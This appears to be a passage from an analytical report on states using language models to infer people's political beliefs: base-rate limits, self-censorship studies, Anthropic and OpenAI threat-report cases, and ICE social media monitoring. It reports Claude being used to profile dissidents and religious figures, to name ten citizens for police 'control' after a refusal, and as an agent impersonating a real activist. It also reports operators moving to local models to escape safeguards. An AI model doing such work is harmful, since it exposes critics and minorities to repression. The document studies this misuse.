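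Strict cutoffs also tend to pick out people who speak openly, because models give their highest confidence scores to texts that all but state a view. Sageman makes a similar point about terrorism: the false positives from detection tools are mostly overt sympathisers. A government that acted only on the surest guesses would find mainly the critics it could have found by searching for slogans, and would miss most of those who hide their opposition. A low base rate therefore offers little protection to critics who write openly under their own names.

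### Does inaccuracy limit the harm?

Some researchers argue that repression degrades the data it depends on. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that citizens who fear punishment change what they write, so the data contain less useful information for training AI. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, says in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that this weakness matters most in a crisis, because people suddenly write things they had kept to themselves, which are unlike anything in the model's training data.

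A state could fill the gap with posts from freer countries. Yang and Roberts warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies help AI used for repression elsewhere. Law (2026), an exiled Hong Kong activist, doubts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that such posts would solve the problem, because the coded language of Chinese platforms differs from what people write on X or Facebook. Law also advises Chinese speakers on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the state cannot collect their coded language.

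Concealment also hurts opponents, because people who hide their views cannot see how many others share them. The formal model in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) is based on the observation that harsh repression leaves the ruler's popularity unclear to the opposition too.

A second argument is about where to set the cutoff for flagging someone. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian describe an "autocrat's calibration dilemma" in which a low cutoff leads the state to punish so many harmless people that it provokes a backlash, while a high one leads it to miss real opponents. In their account, Beijing swings between the two, tightening control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening it.

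How much this restrains a government depends on whether it minds making mistakes. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of Chinese politics who took part in the same interview, argues that Chinese officials will accept a great many false positives to avoid any false negatives, and that this led to mass internment. She thinks a backlash comes only when the mistakes reach a large share of the population, as the Covid lockdowns did. If she is right, specificity matters a good deal. In the worked example, a specificity of 0.8 means wrongly flagging one person in five, which the public would notice if arrests followed. At 0.99 it is one in a hundred, and most people might never meet a victim. Roberts concludes that better accuracy could strengthen a surveillance system by reducing the backlash.

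Even a crude filter can be useful, because it reduces the number of accounts people have to read. In *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Schneier on Security, 2006), the security expert Bruce Schneier used the base rate to argue against mass surveillance for terrorists. A reader commented that a system with 3 million false positives would be a problem, but one with 30,000 could be useful. In the example with both rates at 0.8, an analyst who read accounts at random would find one dissident per 100 accounts, while one who read only flagged accounts would find one in about 26. At ten minutes per account, 17 people could read all 206,000 flagged accounts in a year, while reading the whole million would take 83 people. Law describes Chinese censorship as working this way, with AI making the first pass and people deciding the doubtful cases.

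Doctors accept similar odds in screening. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, experts consider a positive predictive value of 5% to 25% good enough for screening the general population, and mammograms for women aged 50 and over achieve 14%, the same as the two-stage search for dissidents. But a patient who gets a false alarm accepts a further scan because early treatment might save their life, while someone whom the police wrongly suspect of dissent gains nothing from being investigated. A dissident whom the police correctly identify may go to prison, so a perfectly accurate system would prevent false suspicion but be worse for dissidents.

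The two pieces of evidence on whether such systems work overall point in different directions. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, note that recorded incidents of public dissent in China have kept rising as surveillance has deepened, though they accept that surveillance may be suppressing others. In "AI-tocracy", summarised in ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*, the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman argue instead that AI suppresses dissent and that the state's spending on it encourages further innovation. Their evidence mainly concerns facial recognition, which identifies people at a protest without having to guess their beliefs, so it reveals little about how well inference from text works.

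Inaccuracy seems to be a poor safeguard against misuse. It limits a government that needs to find hidden opponents without alarming everyone else, but it does much less to limit one that wants a list of suspects and can question them with little trouble.

### Do people censor themselves?

A surveillance system can also silence people it never detects. If people believe that the state can read their views, they may keep quiet even if it can't. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Researchers have tested this chilling effect in several ways.

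The best evidence from an autocracy is a survey experiment in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026), which randomly assigned 5,025 people in Kazakhstan to three groups in November 2023. One group read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, one read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and one read neither message. All three were then asked sensitive questions about politics. The surveillance message lowered the share of sensitive questions that people answered by 3.3 percentage points overall and by 4.2 points on domestic politics. The encryption message had no detectable effect.

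The average drop of three points is small, but it was 6.1 points among people who regularly used foreign media and 0.9 among everyone else. The reminder therefore mainly discouraged people who were otherwise more willing to give political opinions. The experiment probably understates the effect of surveillance, because Kazakhs in the comparison group also knew that their government monitored the internet. It also measured survey answers, which may not reflect what people post.

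Wang and Mayer (2022), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, took tweets that Hong Kong users had written in 2019, before China imposed a national security law on the city in June 2020, and checked in 2022 whether they still existed. Among accounts that were still public, 34.1% of the Hong Kong tweets had gone, compared with 15.0% in a control group of randomly drawn Twitter users. But the rate was also high in other cities, at 28.6% in New York, 27.9% in Tokyo and 33.9% in Taipei. Wang and Mayer suggest that Taiwanese users may also fear the law, since it claims to cover speech abroad, but New Yorkers presumably don't. The gap that could plausibly be due to the law is therefore closer to six percentage points than nineteen.

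Their second result is more persuasive. They followed 1,500 Hong Kong users from 2019 to mid-2022 and counted posts with politically sensitive keywords. The share of such posts rose until the law took effect and then fell steadily, while posts about food, travel and entertainment stayed level. The end of the 2019 protests may explain part of the fall, and Wang and Mayer did not try to separate its effect from the law's. Users also faced the threat of prosecution, with at least 100 arrests in the first six months, and that is far more frightening than knowing that a program might be reading one's posts.

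Evidence from democracies is mixed. Many of the early studies examined how people's behaviour changed after Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. Penney (2016) found a significant fall in views of 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles, and Marthews and Tucker (2017) found a fall in sensitive Google searches across 41 countries. In a survey by the writers' association PEN America, reported by The Intercept (2016), one in six writers had curbed what they wrote. The first two studies are before-and-after comparisons, which can't rule out other causes, and the PEN figure is self-reported.

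Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, ran a more careful test in Switzerland in autumn 2023. They prompted 827 internet users 19 times over six weeks, each time deciding at random whether to show them an account of how companies and governments collect personal data. People felt less comfortable sharing opinions, searching for information and disclosing personal details when they had seen more of these accounts than usual. But people who saw more of them over the whole six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer, so the effect may be temporary. The researchers measured comfort rather than behavior, so they can't show that anyone posted less.

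Festic and colleagues list other studies that found little self-censorship. A German law against online hate speech led to slightly more deleted comments on Facebook pages, but there was no other sign of self-censorship. A panel study of 504 people in Hong Kong found no direct effect of the security law on expression, although opponents of the government feared the law more.

The evidence on exiles comes from interviews. *Silenced by Surveillance*, a 2025 essay by Siena Anstis and Ronald Deibert for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes more than 80 interviews with activists and journalists abroad who believed their home governments had targeted them digitally. A blogger from Yemen living in Belgium described starting to write, picturing family members, and stopping. Others had cut contact with fellow emigrants or given up activism altogether. The researchers sought out people who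 felt targeted, so the interviews can't show how common such reactions are. Most of the threats were hacking, spyware and harassment, and none of the interviews isolates the effect of software that guesses beliefs.

Self-censorship usually means avoiding sensitive subjects, and that may not help against belief inference, which also works on posts about cars or music. The only complete protection is to write nothing. *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) cites a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement document on social media monitoring under which users can opt out by not posting. Nobody appears to have tested whether people stop making harmless remarks when they learn that a model can infer their politics from them. Karpa's design would suit this question, with one group reading that the government monitors political posts and another that it infers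 political views from everything they write.

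## How have state-linked operators used language models to sort people by belief?

The operators that AI companies have caught usually started with people or communities whose beliefs they already knew, or thought they knew, and used a language model to collect, summarise and rank material about them. Most were not screening whole populations for hidden dissent. The fullest account is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its surveillance chapter covers operations that Anthropic found and disrupted between January and July 2026. In one of them, the operator had Claude assign political leanings to strangers from their social media posts. Nobody has published a figure for how often that operation, or any other, guessed correctly.

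Governments sorted people by suspected belief long before language models. In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, police built a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined checkpoint records, phone checks and officers' reports. In 2019, Human Rights Watch analysed a police app connected to the database and found that officers had instructions to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as enthusiastically raising money for mosques. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. In Russia, the communications regulator Roskomnadzor announced a program called Oculus in 2023, which searches images and videos for banned material such as calls to join unauthorised protests. The Xinjiang platform relied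 mainly on records of behaviour and Oculus looks for banned content, whereas an operator can ask a language model what the writer of an ordinary post probably believes.

### A commercial platform for Iran and the Gulf

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account whose user was building a platform to monitor social media in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting for it.

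The operator sent Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leaning, among other details, with a confidence rating for each answer. The six demographic groups were urban, rural, youth, clerical, military and diaspora. For users living abroad, the system recorded where they were and whether they supported or opposed the government. At that rate, a million posts would take about 40,000 requests, which a short script can send without supervision.

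The platform produced a briefing in formal Arabic, styled like a government document, that broke down sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended messages to counter unwelcome opinions. Anthropic concludes that the likely customers were Arabic speakers in the Gulf, so Iran's neighbours were probably interested in the people whom the platform sorted into supporters and opponents of Tehran.

The design has several weaknesses. The posts in a batch seem to have come from different people, so a guess about someone might rest on a single post. Models do badly with so little text, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the single posts by ordinary Americans in Pagan and colleagues' study. Posts about Iran may be more openly political than those, which would make the task easier. The six groups also overlap. For example, a conscript from a village is young, rural and in the military.

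Anthropic published a list of invented social media handles, arranged by segment of the population, that the operator had placed in a "synthetic training corpus". This suggests that at least part of the platform learned from made-up posts. If a language model writes the posts of an imaginary cleric who opposes the regime, a classifier trained on them learns the model's stereotype of such a person. The operator could then see very high scores on other invented posts without knowing the classifier's error rate on real Iranians.

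The operator also had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas meant to pass as supporters or opponents of the regime, and prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts. *When your "friends" spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023), an investigation for the journalism network Forbidden Stories, describes the likely purpose of such accounts, based on a 93-page S2T brochure that hackers took from the Colombian military. The brochure showed clients how to befriend a target through a fake account, collect contact details or enter closed groups, and then send a link that installs spyware. A cover letter listed "anti-government activists" with terrorists and cyber criminals among the groups the tools would help to fight, and one workflow began with a "database of known activists".

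Sorting people by belief would be an early step in such a chain, because it helps the client decide whom the fake accounts should approach. Anthropic found the platform in its pilot stage and saw no evidence that anyone had used the later steps on real targets before the ban.

S2T claims dozens of clients on five continents. Rueckert identified Bangladesh's military intelligence agency as a probable client, and trade data suggest that an S2T subsidiary made a shipment to the agency in late 2021 or early 2022. S2T did not respond to Rueckert's questions.

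There is better evidence of harm from a competitor's product, a Voyager Labs monitoring tool that Colombian military intelligence used to profile dozens of journalists in 2018 and 2019. The army also used tools of this kind on reporters at Rutas del Conflicto, an independent outlet that covers human rights abuses. One of the reporters took this to mean that the army had classed the outlet as leftist and oppositional. After learning of the profiles, many of the outlet's journalists stopped signing their articles and posting online, and some left the profession. Rueckert doesn't establish whether software assigned the political label or officers assumed it.

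### Iranian case files with an entry for beliefs

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it ties to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Both units fed information into a central case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman listed their national ID, criminal record, social media accounts and beliefs, and had a tab labelled "action".

Anthropic doesn't say whether "beliefs" covered religion, politics or both, who filled in the entry, or whether Claude ever supplied one. Arman is therefore strong evidence that Iranian security agencies record people's beliefs, but it doesn't show how they determine them.

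One of the units had seven departments and offices across the provinces. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 17 a day. In a country of some 90 million people, that pace suggests it was investigating selected individuals. The unit had Claude build a web interface for Arman and analyse 155,216 tweets. (Anthropic gives this count in the case entry but refers to hundreds of thousands of posts in the chapter's introduction.) The analysis produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts for the unit to monitor.

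The method was social network analysis, which maps who replies to, reposts or mentions whom in order to find clusters and well-connected accounts. It tends to pick out prominent people, so many of the 39 were probably open critics whom an officer could have found by reading. It can also mistake a reporter who interviews dissidents, or a loyalist who argues with them every day, for a member of the opposition, because both are closely connected to it. The unit also had Claude assess which posts contained opposition sentiment, and the unit decided what counted as opposition.

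The other unit, based in Qom, built tools to identify the people behind accounts. They included a Firefox extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and harvested the identities of social network users, a program to unmask users of messaging apps, and a phishing page that collected national ID numbers. Police can do little with a guess about the politics of an anonymous account until they know whose it is, so tools like these may do more harm than a better classifier would.

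Anthropic says operators used the Qom unit's tools to monitor and profile Iranians, but doesn't report any arrest or punishment that followed. It also found evidence that the units vetted candidates for official positions. A false entry under "beliefs" could keep a candidate from getting a job, and that person might never learn why.

Another Iranian operator, who worked on software for state systems, exported the contents of a private Telegram group and analysed the connections between its 244 members. Anthropic does not say what the group was about.

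### Dossiers on religious communities

In one Chinese operation, a single person seems to have done the work of an intelligence desk for religious affairs. Anthropic describes four parallel workstreams in which the operator gave Claude material in several languages and received dossiers in Chinese. The material came from Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo and from foreign ones such as Facebook, X and LinkedIn. The targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

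Every dossier followed a template covering the person's activities relating to China, any scandals, and their *zhuāshǒu* (literally "grab handle"), which here means something officials could use to put pressure on them. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings. Claude had instructions to write from "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong an "evil cult".

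The model didn't have to guess the faith of public figures such as a cardinal, so the operator asked Claude to judge their conduct and weak points. Less public targets did require guessing. One was an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. Working there is some evidence of belief, but colleges also employ people who don't share their founders' religion, and the template made no obvious allowance for that.

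In the chapter's introduction, Anthropic says that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that used to take many teams of analysts. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* contains the same figure. The case entry doesn't include that figure or any other count of dossiers, so it's unclear what the figure measures. Anthropic doesn't report harm to any of the targets.

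### Looking for doubters among Uyghurs in Syria

Another operator, working in Chinese, gathered information on Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army in units China regards as terrorist. Separate software extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then matched identities across platforms, mapped contacts and profiled people who might be open to an approach. According to Anthropic, signs of vulnerability included money trouble, separation from family and ideological disillusionment. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese authorities could threaten.

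Members of an armed group have good reason to hide ideological disillusionment, so the operator was attempting the hardest kind of inference. But mistakes matter little to a recruiter, who usually gets no reply after a wrong guess and can try the next person on the list. The person approached bears the risk, because their comrades may find the messages.

The operator contacted people over several days, using Claude to draft messages in Syrian Arabic and translate the replies as they arrived. Claude also played an Arabic-speaking expert who criticised the drafts. The operator, who apparently knew no Arabic, offered money for information about the fighters' units. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone accepted or came to harm.

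### Chinese police and state security

Chinese authorities call the suppression of unrest and dissent "stability maintenance." Anthropic traced three accounts doing this work to a city's cyber police, a police academy student and a local bureau of state security.

The clearest example of a model sorting named citizens came from the student's account. After refusing a related request, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private individuals and assigned them to categories of "control". Officers were to stop some of them from petitioning, summon others for a coercive talk, and closely watch movements and communications. Anthropic doesn't say where the names came from. The student had first asked Claude to process a weekly stability maintenance report, so they probably came from official paperwork and not the citizens' own writing.

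Chinese citizens can legally petition higher authorities with complaints, and the operators wanted to identify likely petitioners and intercept them in advance. A villager who travels to Beijing over unpaid compensation for land may do so because he trusts the central government to overrule local officials. Listing him with dissidents counts a form of loyalty as dissent. There is no public evidence that police acted against the ten.

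The cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate a daily routine of extracting material through a web browser, searching a government surveillance database and writing reports on politically sensitive incidents. The accounts it followed included "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", where a Chinese dissident abroad publishes protest footage and censored news, so the operator didn't need a model to identify that account's politics.

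The state security bureau produced daily briefings on critics overseas and wrote a manual on the method for colleagues, including a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The briefings described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces. Such labels can extend to anyone who works for an organisation or attends its events. The bureau also requested the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and details of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic treats this location scouting as the most serious part of the three cases, though it has no evidence of what happened at the events.

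A separate operation fed Claude 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day and had it score each one for political sensitivity. Claude then rewrote them in approved language, for example changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities", and compiled briefings that listed dissidents, activists and minority communities as threats to stability. Scoring articles rather than people may not protect anyone, because a person interviewed by a foreign newspaper could appear in a briefing if the article scored highly. Some briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out.

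In the Chinese cases, the operators took their categories from existing political doctrine and used Claude mainly to sort people into them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing who the targets are. That fits the evidence so far. But lower costs can still change who gets investigated, because an agency with few analysts has to ignore minor figures whom a model can process in minutes.

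### An opposition group that profiled Iranians

Groups outside government also sort Iranians by belief. Anthropic linked one influence operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's media outlets. Anthropic thinks the operation was likely directed centrally, but it couldn't verify how much control the leadership had.

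The group collected data from more than 500 social media channels and built profiles of people inside Iran. It sorted them by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor its messages.

The group also impersonated a real activist. An AI agent running on Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to a machine. The group analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people. Messages like these probably reveal political views much better than public posts, because people speak more freely to someone they trust.

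The purpose was to persuade and recruit people, and there is no report that anyone suffered for being on the list. But a file that combines Iranians' political alignment with their arrest records would be very useful to the Iranian security services if they obtained it. Anyone the model had wrongly labelled an MEK sympathiser would be in danger too.

### How sure are the attributions?

Anthropic states a level of confidence for some of its attributions and not for others.

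| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks was behind it | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Platform for Iran and the Gulf | S2T, or someone acting for it | None |
| Iranian case files | Units associated with paramilitary domestic security | High |
| Religious dossiers | An intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government | None |
| Uyghurs in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
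| Stability maintenance | City police, a police academy student and a state security bureau | None |
| Scoring of foreign news | A contractor with Chinese government clients | Medium |
| Profiles of Iranians by exiles | People linked to the MEK | None |

Much of the evidence about who ran these operations comes from what the operators typed. One user in the religious affairs operation said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, and the Iranian units' work included tasks from senior officials. Other evidence is circumstantial, such as targets that match a government's known priorities. Anthropic doesn't define its confidence levels or publish the conversations, so outsiders can't check its reasoning. The S2T case has the most outside support because the platform resembled the one in a brochure that Forbidden Stories obtained three years earlier, but the match is inconclusive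 because rival vendors sell similar products.

An agency's daily briefing is probably in use, but a contractor may be building a demonstration for a client who never buys it. The operator in the Syrian case was also drafting bids and brochures to sell surveillance platforms to Chinese government bodies.

### What ChatGPT users revealed

OpenAI has published similar cases since early 2025. In most, its users described or planned surveillance, and any actual monitoring took place elsewhere.

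OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes the earliest case, which involved a group of accounts that probably originated in China. The users had ChatGPT write sales pitches and debug code for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool read posts and comments from sites such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit and looked for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who were watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify the claims or determine whether anyone had used the code.

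The code most often specified Llama 3.1 8B for the analysis, through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. In Lee and colleagues' study, this small Meta model barely beat chance on single Reddit texts. The task in the sales pitch was easier, because the subject of a call to attend a demonstration is explicit. If the operators had asked the same model to infer the politics of people who had posted once or twice about something else, its answers would probably have been nearly worthless.

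OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan six foreign platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, purportedly for a government client. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed as "Uyghur-related and high-risk", a category the user never defined. It would have taken that classification from the police records, along with any mistakes in them, and would not have analyzed anyone's writing. OpenAI could not confirm that either system existed, and it describes the cases as a limited snapshot of activity by individual users.

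OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish where they worked. They asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" information posted by "key persons", store it, analyse videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data. The authorities would have a watchlist before the system collected any posts, so the base rate of "harmful" posts could be far higher among the people on it than in the general population. That would make the system's flags more reliable, if those people belong on the list.

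### Chinese models at home

The most detailed claims about Chinese security agencies' own use of AI appear in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). It describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The user's province had 300 operators, according to one status report. The user also described using AI systematically for monitoring, profiling and translation, among other tasks. According to a monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images.

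OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The claim is plausible, because any police force with suitable computers can run these models without telling anyone. But "experimented with" might describe anything from an afternoon of testing to a fully working system, and people exaggerate in reports to their superiors. It is also unclear from the account whether the teams asked the models to infer beliefs or only to translate and sort posts.

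The user also claimed that the operations had harmed people. According to the user, police had arrested and interrogated a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, officers might make false accusations against suspects to employers or landlords, and operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently lived in the United States. OpenAI could not check these claims about offline events. It found online traces of several other claims, including a fake obituary for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive, that spread in 2023.

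Of these cases, the woman's arrest comes closest to a known punishment for a belief. Belief inference probably had little to do with it, because the view in a pro-Taiwan tweet is already explicit and the police needed to find out who had written it.

No published case concerns the Ethnic Unity Law that China adopted in 2026, so it is not known whether officials use language models to enforce it.

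Evidence about domestic systems is likely to remain thin, because foreign companies can't detect operators who never use their services. According to Axios, Klein observed that some operators switched to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans made Claude too troublesome to use. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for state intelligence, and the platform runs entirely on local models.

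### Were the guesses right?

Kate Pundyk, Siena Anstis and Marcus Michaelsen of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to civil society, reviewed Anthropic's cases in a commentary, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026). According to a Chinese-language summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), they consider the operational detail rare and valuable, but caution that it reflects what one company could detect over a short period, that some attributions are uncertain, and that it does not prove that the reconnaissance led to physical attacks.

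The sample is also skewed because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which it says aren't typical misuse. Some of the operators in China and Iran used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach a service that Anthropic doesn't offer there. An agency satisfied with a domestic model has no reason to do this, so the operators in these reports may be those whose employers had nothing better, or who were working on their own initiative. The cases therefore show that state-linked operators do these things, but not how common it is.

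Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports whether any inference was correct. The companies can see the posts an operator submits and the answers a model returns, but they don't know what the writers really think. The operators probably didn't know either. S2T's confidence ratings would have been useful only if someone had compared them with the real views of a sample of the writers, and Anthropic mentions no such comparison. If a model wrongly classified an Iranian student in Germany as an opponent of the regime, the AI company, the vendor and the student would have no way to find out.

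Anthropic could measure part of this because it has the operators' instructions. It could give Claude batches of 25 posts by Persian speakers who had described their politics in a confidential survey, and have it sort them into the same six groups and two camps. It could then count how many people with no strong view of the government Claude classed as opponents. The test would need the participants' consent and careful handling of the data. Publishing the results might help the next vendor improve its prompt, but a single figure, such as the false positive rate, would reveal very little.

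## How do the United States and other democracies screen online speech?

The evidence about democracies comes mainly from contracts, privacy assessments and court testimony, rather than from AI companies that caught someone misusing a chatbot. It shows that US immigration authorities search social media for criticism of themselves and have tried to deport foreign students over published opinions. There is much less evidence about the software they use. The State Department reportedly used some form of AI to look for students who supported Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, but no public record shows a US or British agency using a language model to guess what people believe.

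### ICE's search for criticism

On 1 December 2026, the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, planned to monitor "all social media activities" in real time. Their main evidence was a May 2025 ICE work statement for contractors. According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), the contractor was to watch nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and LinkedIn, and send ICE daily summaries that flagged negative references to the agency. It was also to rate posts about ICE as positive, neutral or negative, and to track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months.

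In *Threat Mitigation and Monitoring* (2025), a notice dated 4 June, ICE gave small businesses a week to show that they could carry out the plan. Sixteen companies bid, and in September ICE chose Amivero, of Reston, Virginia. The contract is worth up to about $8.2 million over three years and calls for an average of 15 full-time staff. That comes to roughly $182,000 per worker per year, so most of the money probably pays for analysts rather than software.

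ICE has sought this service since at least 2020, when its *Request for Proposal (RFP) 70CMSW20R00000002* (2020) required real-time monitoring of all social media, sentiment ratings and a count of negative references to ICE. A later, undated draft repeats nearly all of these requirements. It probably belongs to a request that HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, dates to November 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. HigherGov's *Internet Based Threat Risk Mitigation and Monitoring Services* lists the 2025 work as a follow-on to an existing contract. The 2020 request and the later draft both cite a rise in threats "over the last two years", wording that ICE evidently copied, and both list Vine, a video app that closed in 2017, among the sites to watch.

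Since 2025, ICE seems to have changed how it uses the results. The Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by ICE employees, runs the contract. YAC News, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that this office coordinated much of the agency's campaign against online critics, and that its agents have tracked critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station. The undated draft gave the contractor 24 hours after identifying a threat to report on the person, including their Social Security number, addresses, vehicle registration and criminal record where available. The contractor could read only public posts and could not interact with the people who wrote them.

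### How the system picks out posts

Keyword search is the best-documented method. In a privacy assessment approved in August 2025, ICE stated that every tool its two monitoring offices use runs searches built on "threat-based keywords". A search for "ICE" near "shoot" would find both a threat against an agent and a news story about an agent who had shot someone.

Amivero is required on paper to score sentiment, but nobody has published any of its daily reports, so it is unclear how the firm does the scoring or how well. The method suits its purpose poorly, because a post's tone can differ from its stance. A crude scorer could count a post about "vile thugs" attacking brave ICE agents as a negative reference to ICE.

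The requirements for assessing people who make threats come closest to belief inference. In both the 2020 request and the later draft, ICE asked for psychological profiles and for signs that a person is prone to violence, including "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". Empathy with a group is a belief, and ICE didn't specify which groups it meant. A contractor could interpret this narrowly or include everyone who had posted in support of a protest where someone threw a bottle.

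Language models do not appear in either version's task list, and the first version predates ChatGPT by more than two years. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the Monitor and the Berkeley researchers count the current program among thousands of AI tools in federal agencies, but "AI tool" could mean anything from a simple sentiment scorer to a chatbot. In the undated draft, ICE disclaimed any control over the contractor's methods. If the current contract has the same term, an analyst could paste a critic's posts into a language model and ask for a profile without needing ICE to approve the method.

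### Threats or criticism?

ICE says it aims to protect its staff, buildings and operations. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), denies conducting mass surveillance or trying to suppress free speech. DHS says that officers face coordinated campaigns of violence, and that death threats against them have risen by 8,000% since Donald Trump returned to office. That would mean 81 times as many threats, but DHS refused to give the annual counts, so the number could have risen from 2 to 162 or from 200 to 16,200.

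Critics accept that some threats are real but say ICE is searching far more widely than necessary. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer, told the Monitor that threats to agents could not justify collecting personal information wholesale. Jeramie Scott, a lawyer quoted in EPIC's *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'*, thinks ICE is using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it doesn't like. Lauren Regan, a lawyer whose clients include people that the government investigated for what they posted, said those cases were about rude remarks and came nowhere near a "true threat", which the US Constitution doesn't protect. Her clients may not be typical, since people who have made serious threats may need a different kind of lawyer.

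The contract requirements support the critics on one point, since an agency looking only for threats would not need a daily count of negative references. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, goes further and describes the plan as a search for signs of dissent. That overstates the evidence, because ICE asked for data on criticism of itself, not on opposition to the government in general. Many people who criticize ICE do not oppose the government as a whole.

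In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a New York content creator, while she was working at a polling site. They gave her a written warning over a post that named Jonathan Ross, the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete it. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had posted Ross's home address, which she denies, and she has reportedly not been charged. A search for Ross's name would have found the post, so nobody had to infer Gonyea's beliefs.

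The government's main obstacle with anonymous critics is finding out who they are. *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'* (lamplighter, 2026), a post on the Drudge Retort forum, quotes the Monitor as reporting that the government has ordered social media companies to reveal users' identities in hundreds of cases. DHS says the subpoenas at issue came from investigations into threats and the publication of officers' personal details.

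### Social media searches for deportation

ICE also reads social media to find people it wants to deport. In an October 2025 draft, *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract*, the agency sought analysts to help identify and locate immigrants. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits open source intelligence social media contract* quotes the aim as finding a person's addresses, vehicles and associates. This stated aim doesn't require guessing a person's opinions.

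The analysts would work around the clock and have as little as 30 minutes to produce a dossier in urgent cases, according to Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025). The researcher Nicole Bennett, who wrote the article, warns that friends, relatives and fellow organisers of a flagged person can come under scrutiny too. Her worry is reasonable because the contract explicitly covers associates, but it concerns people's connections rather than their beliefs.

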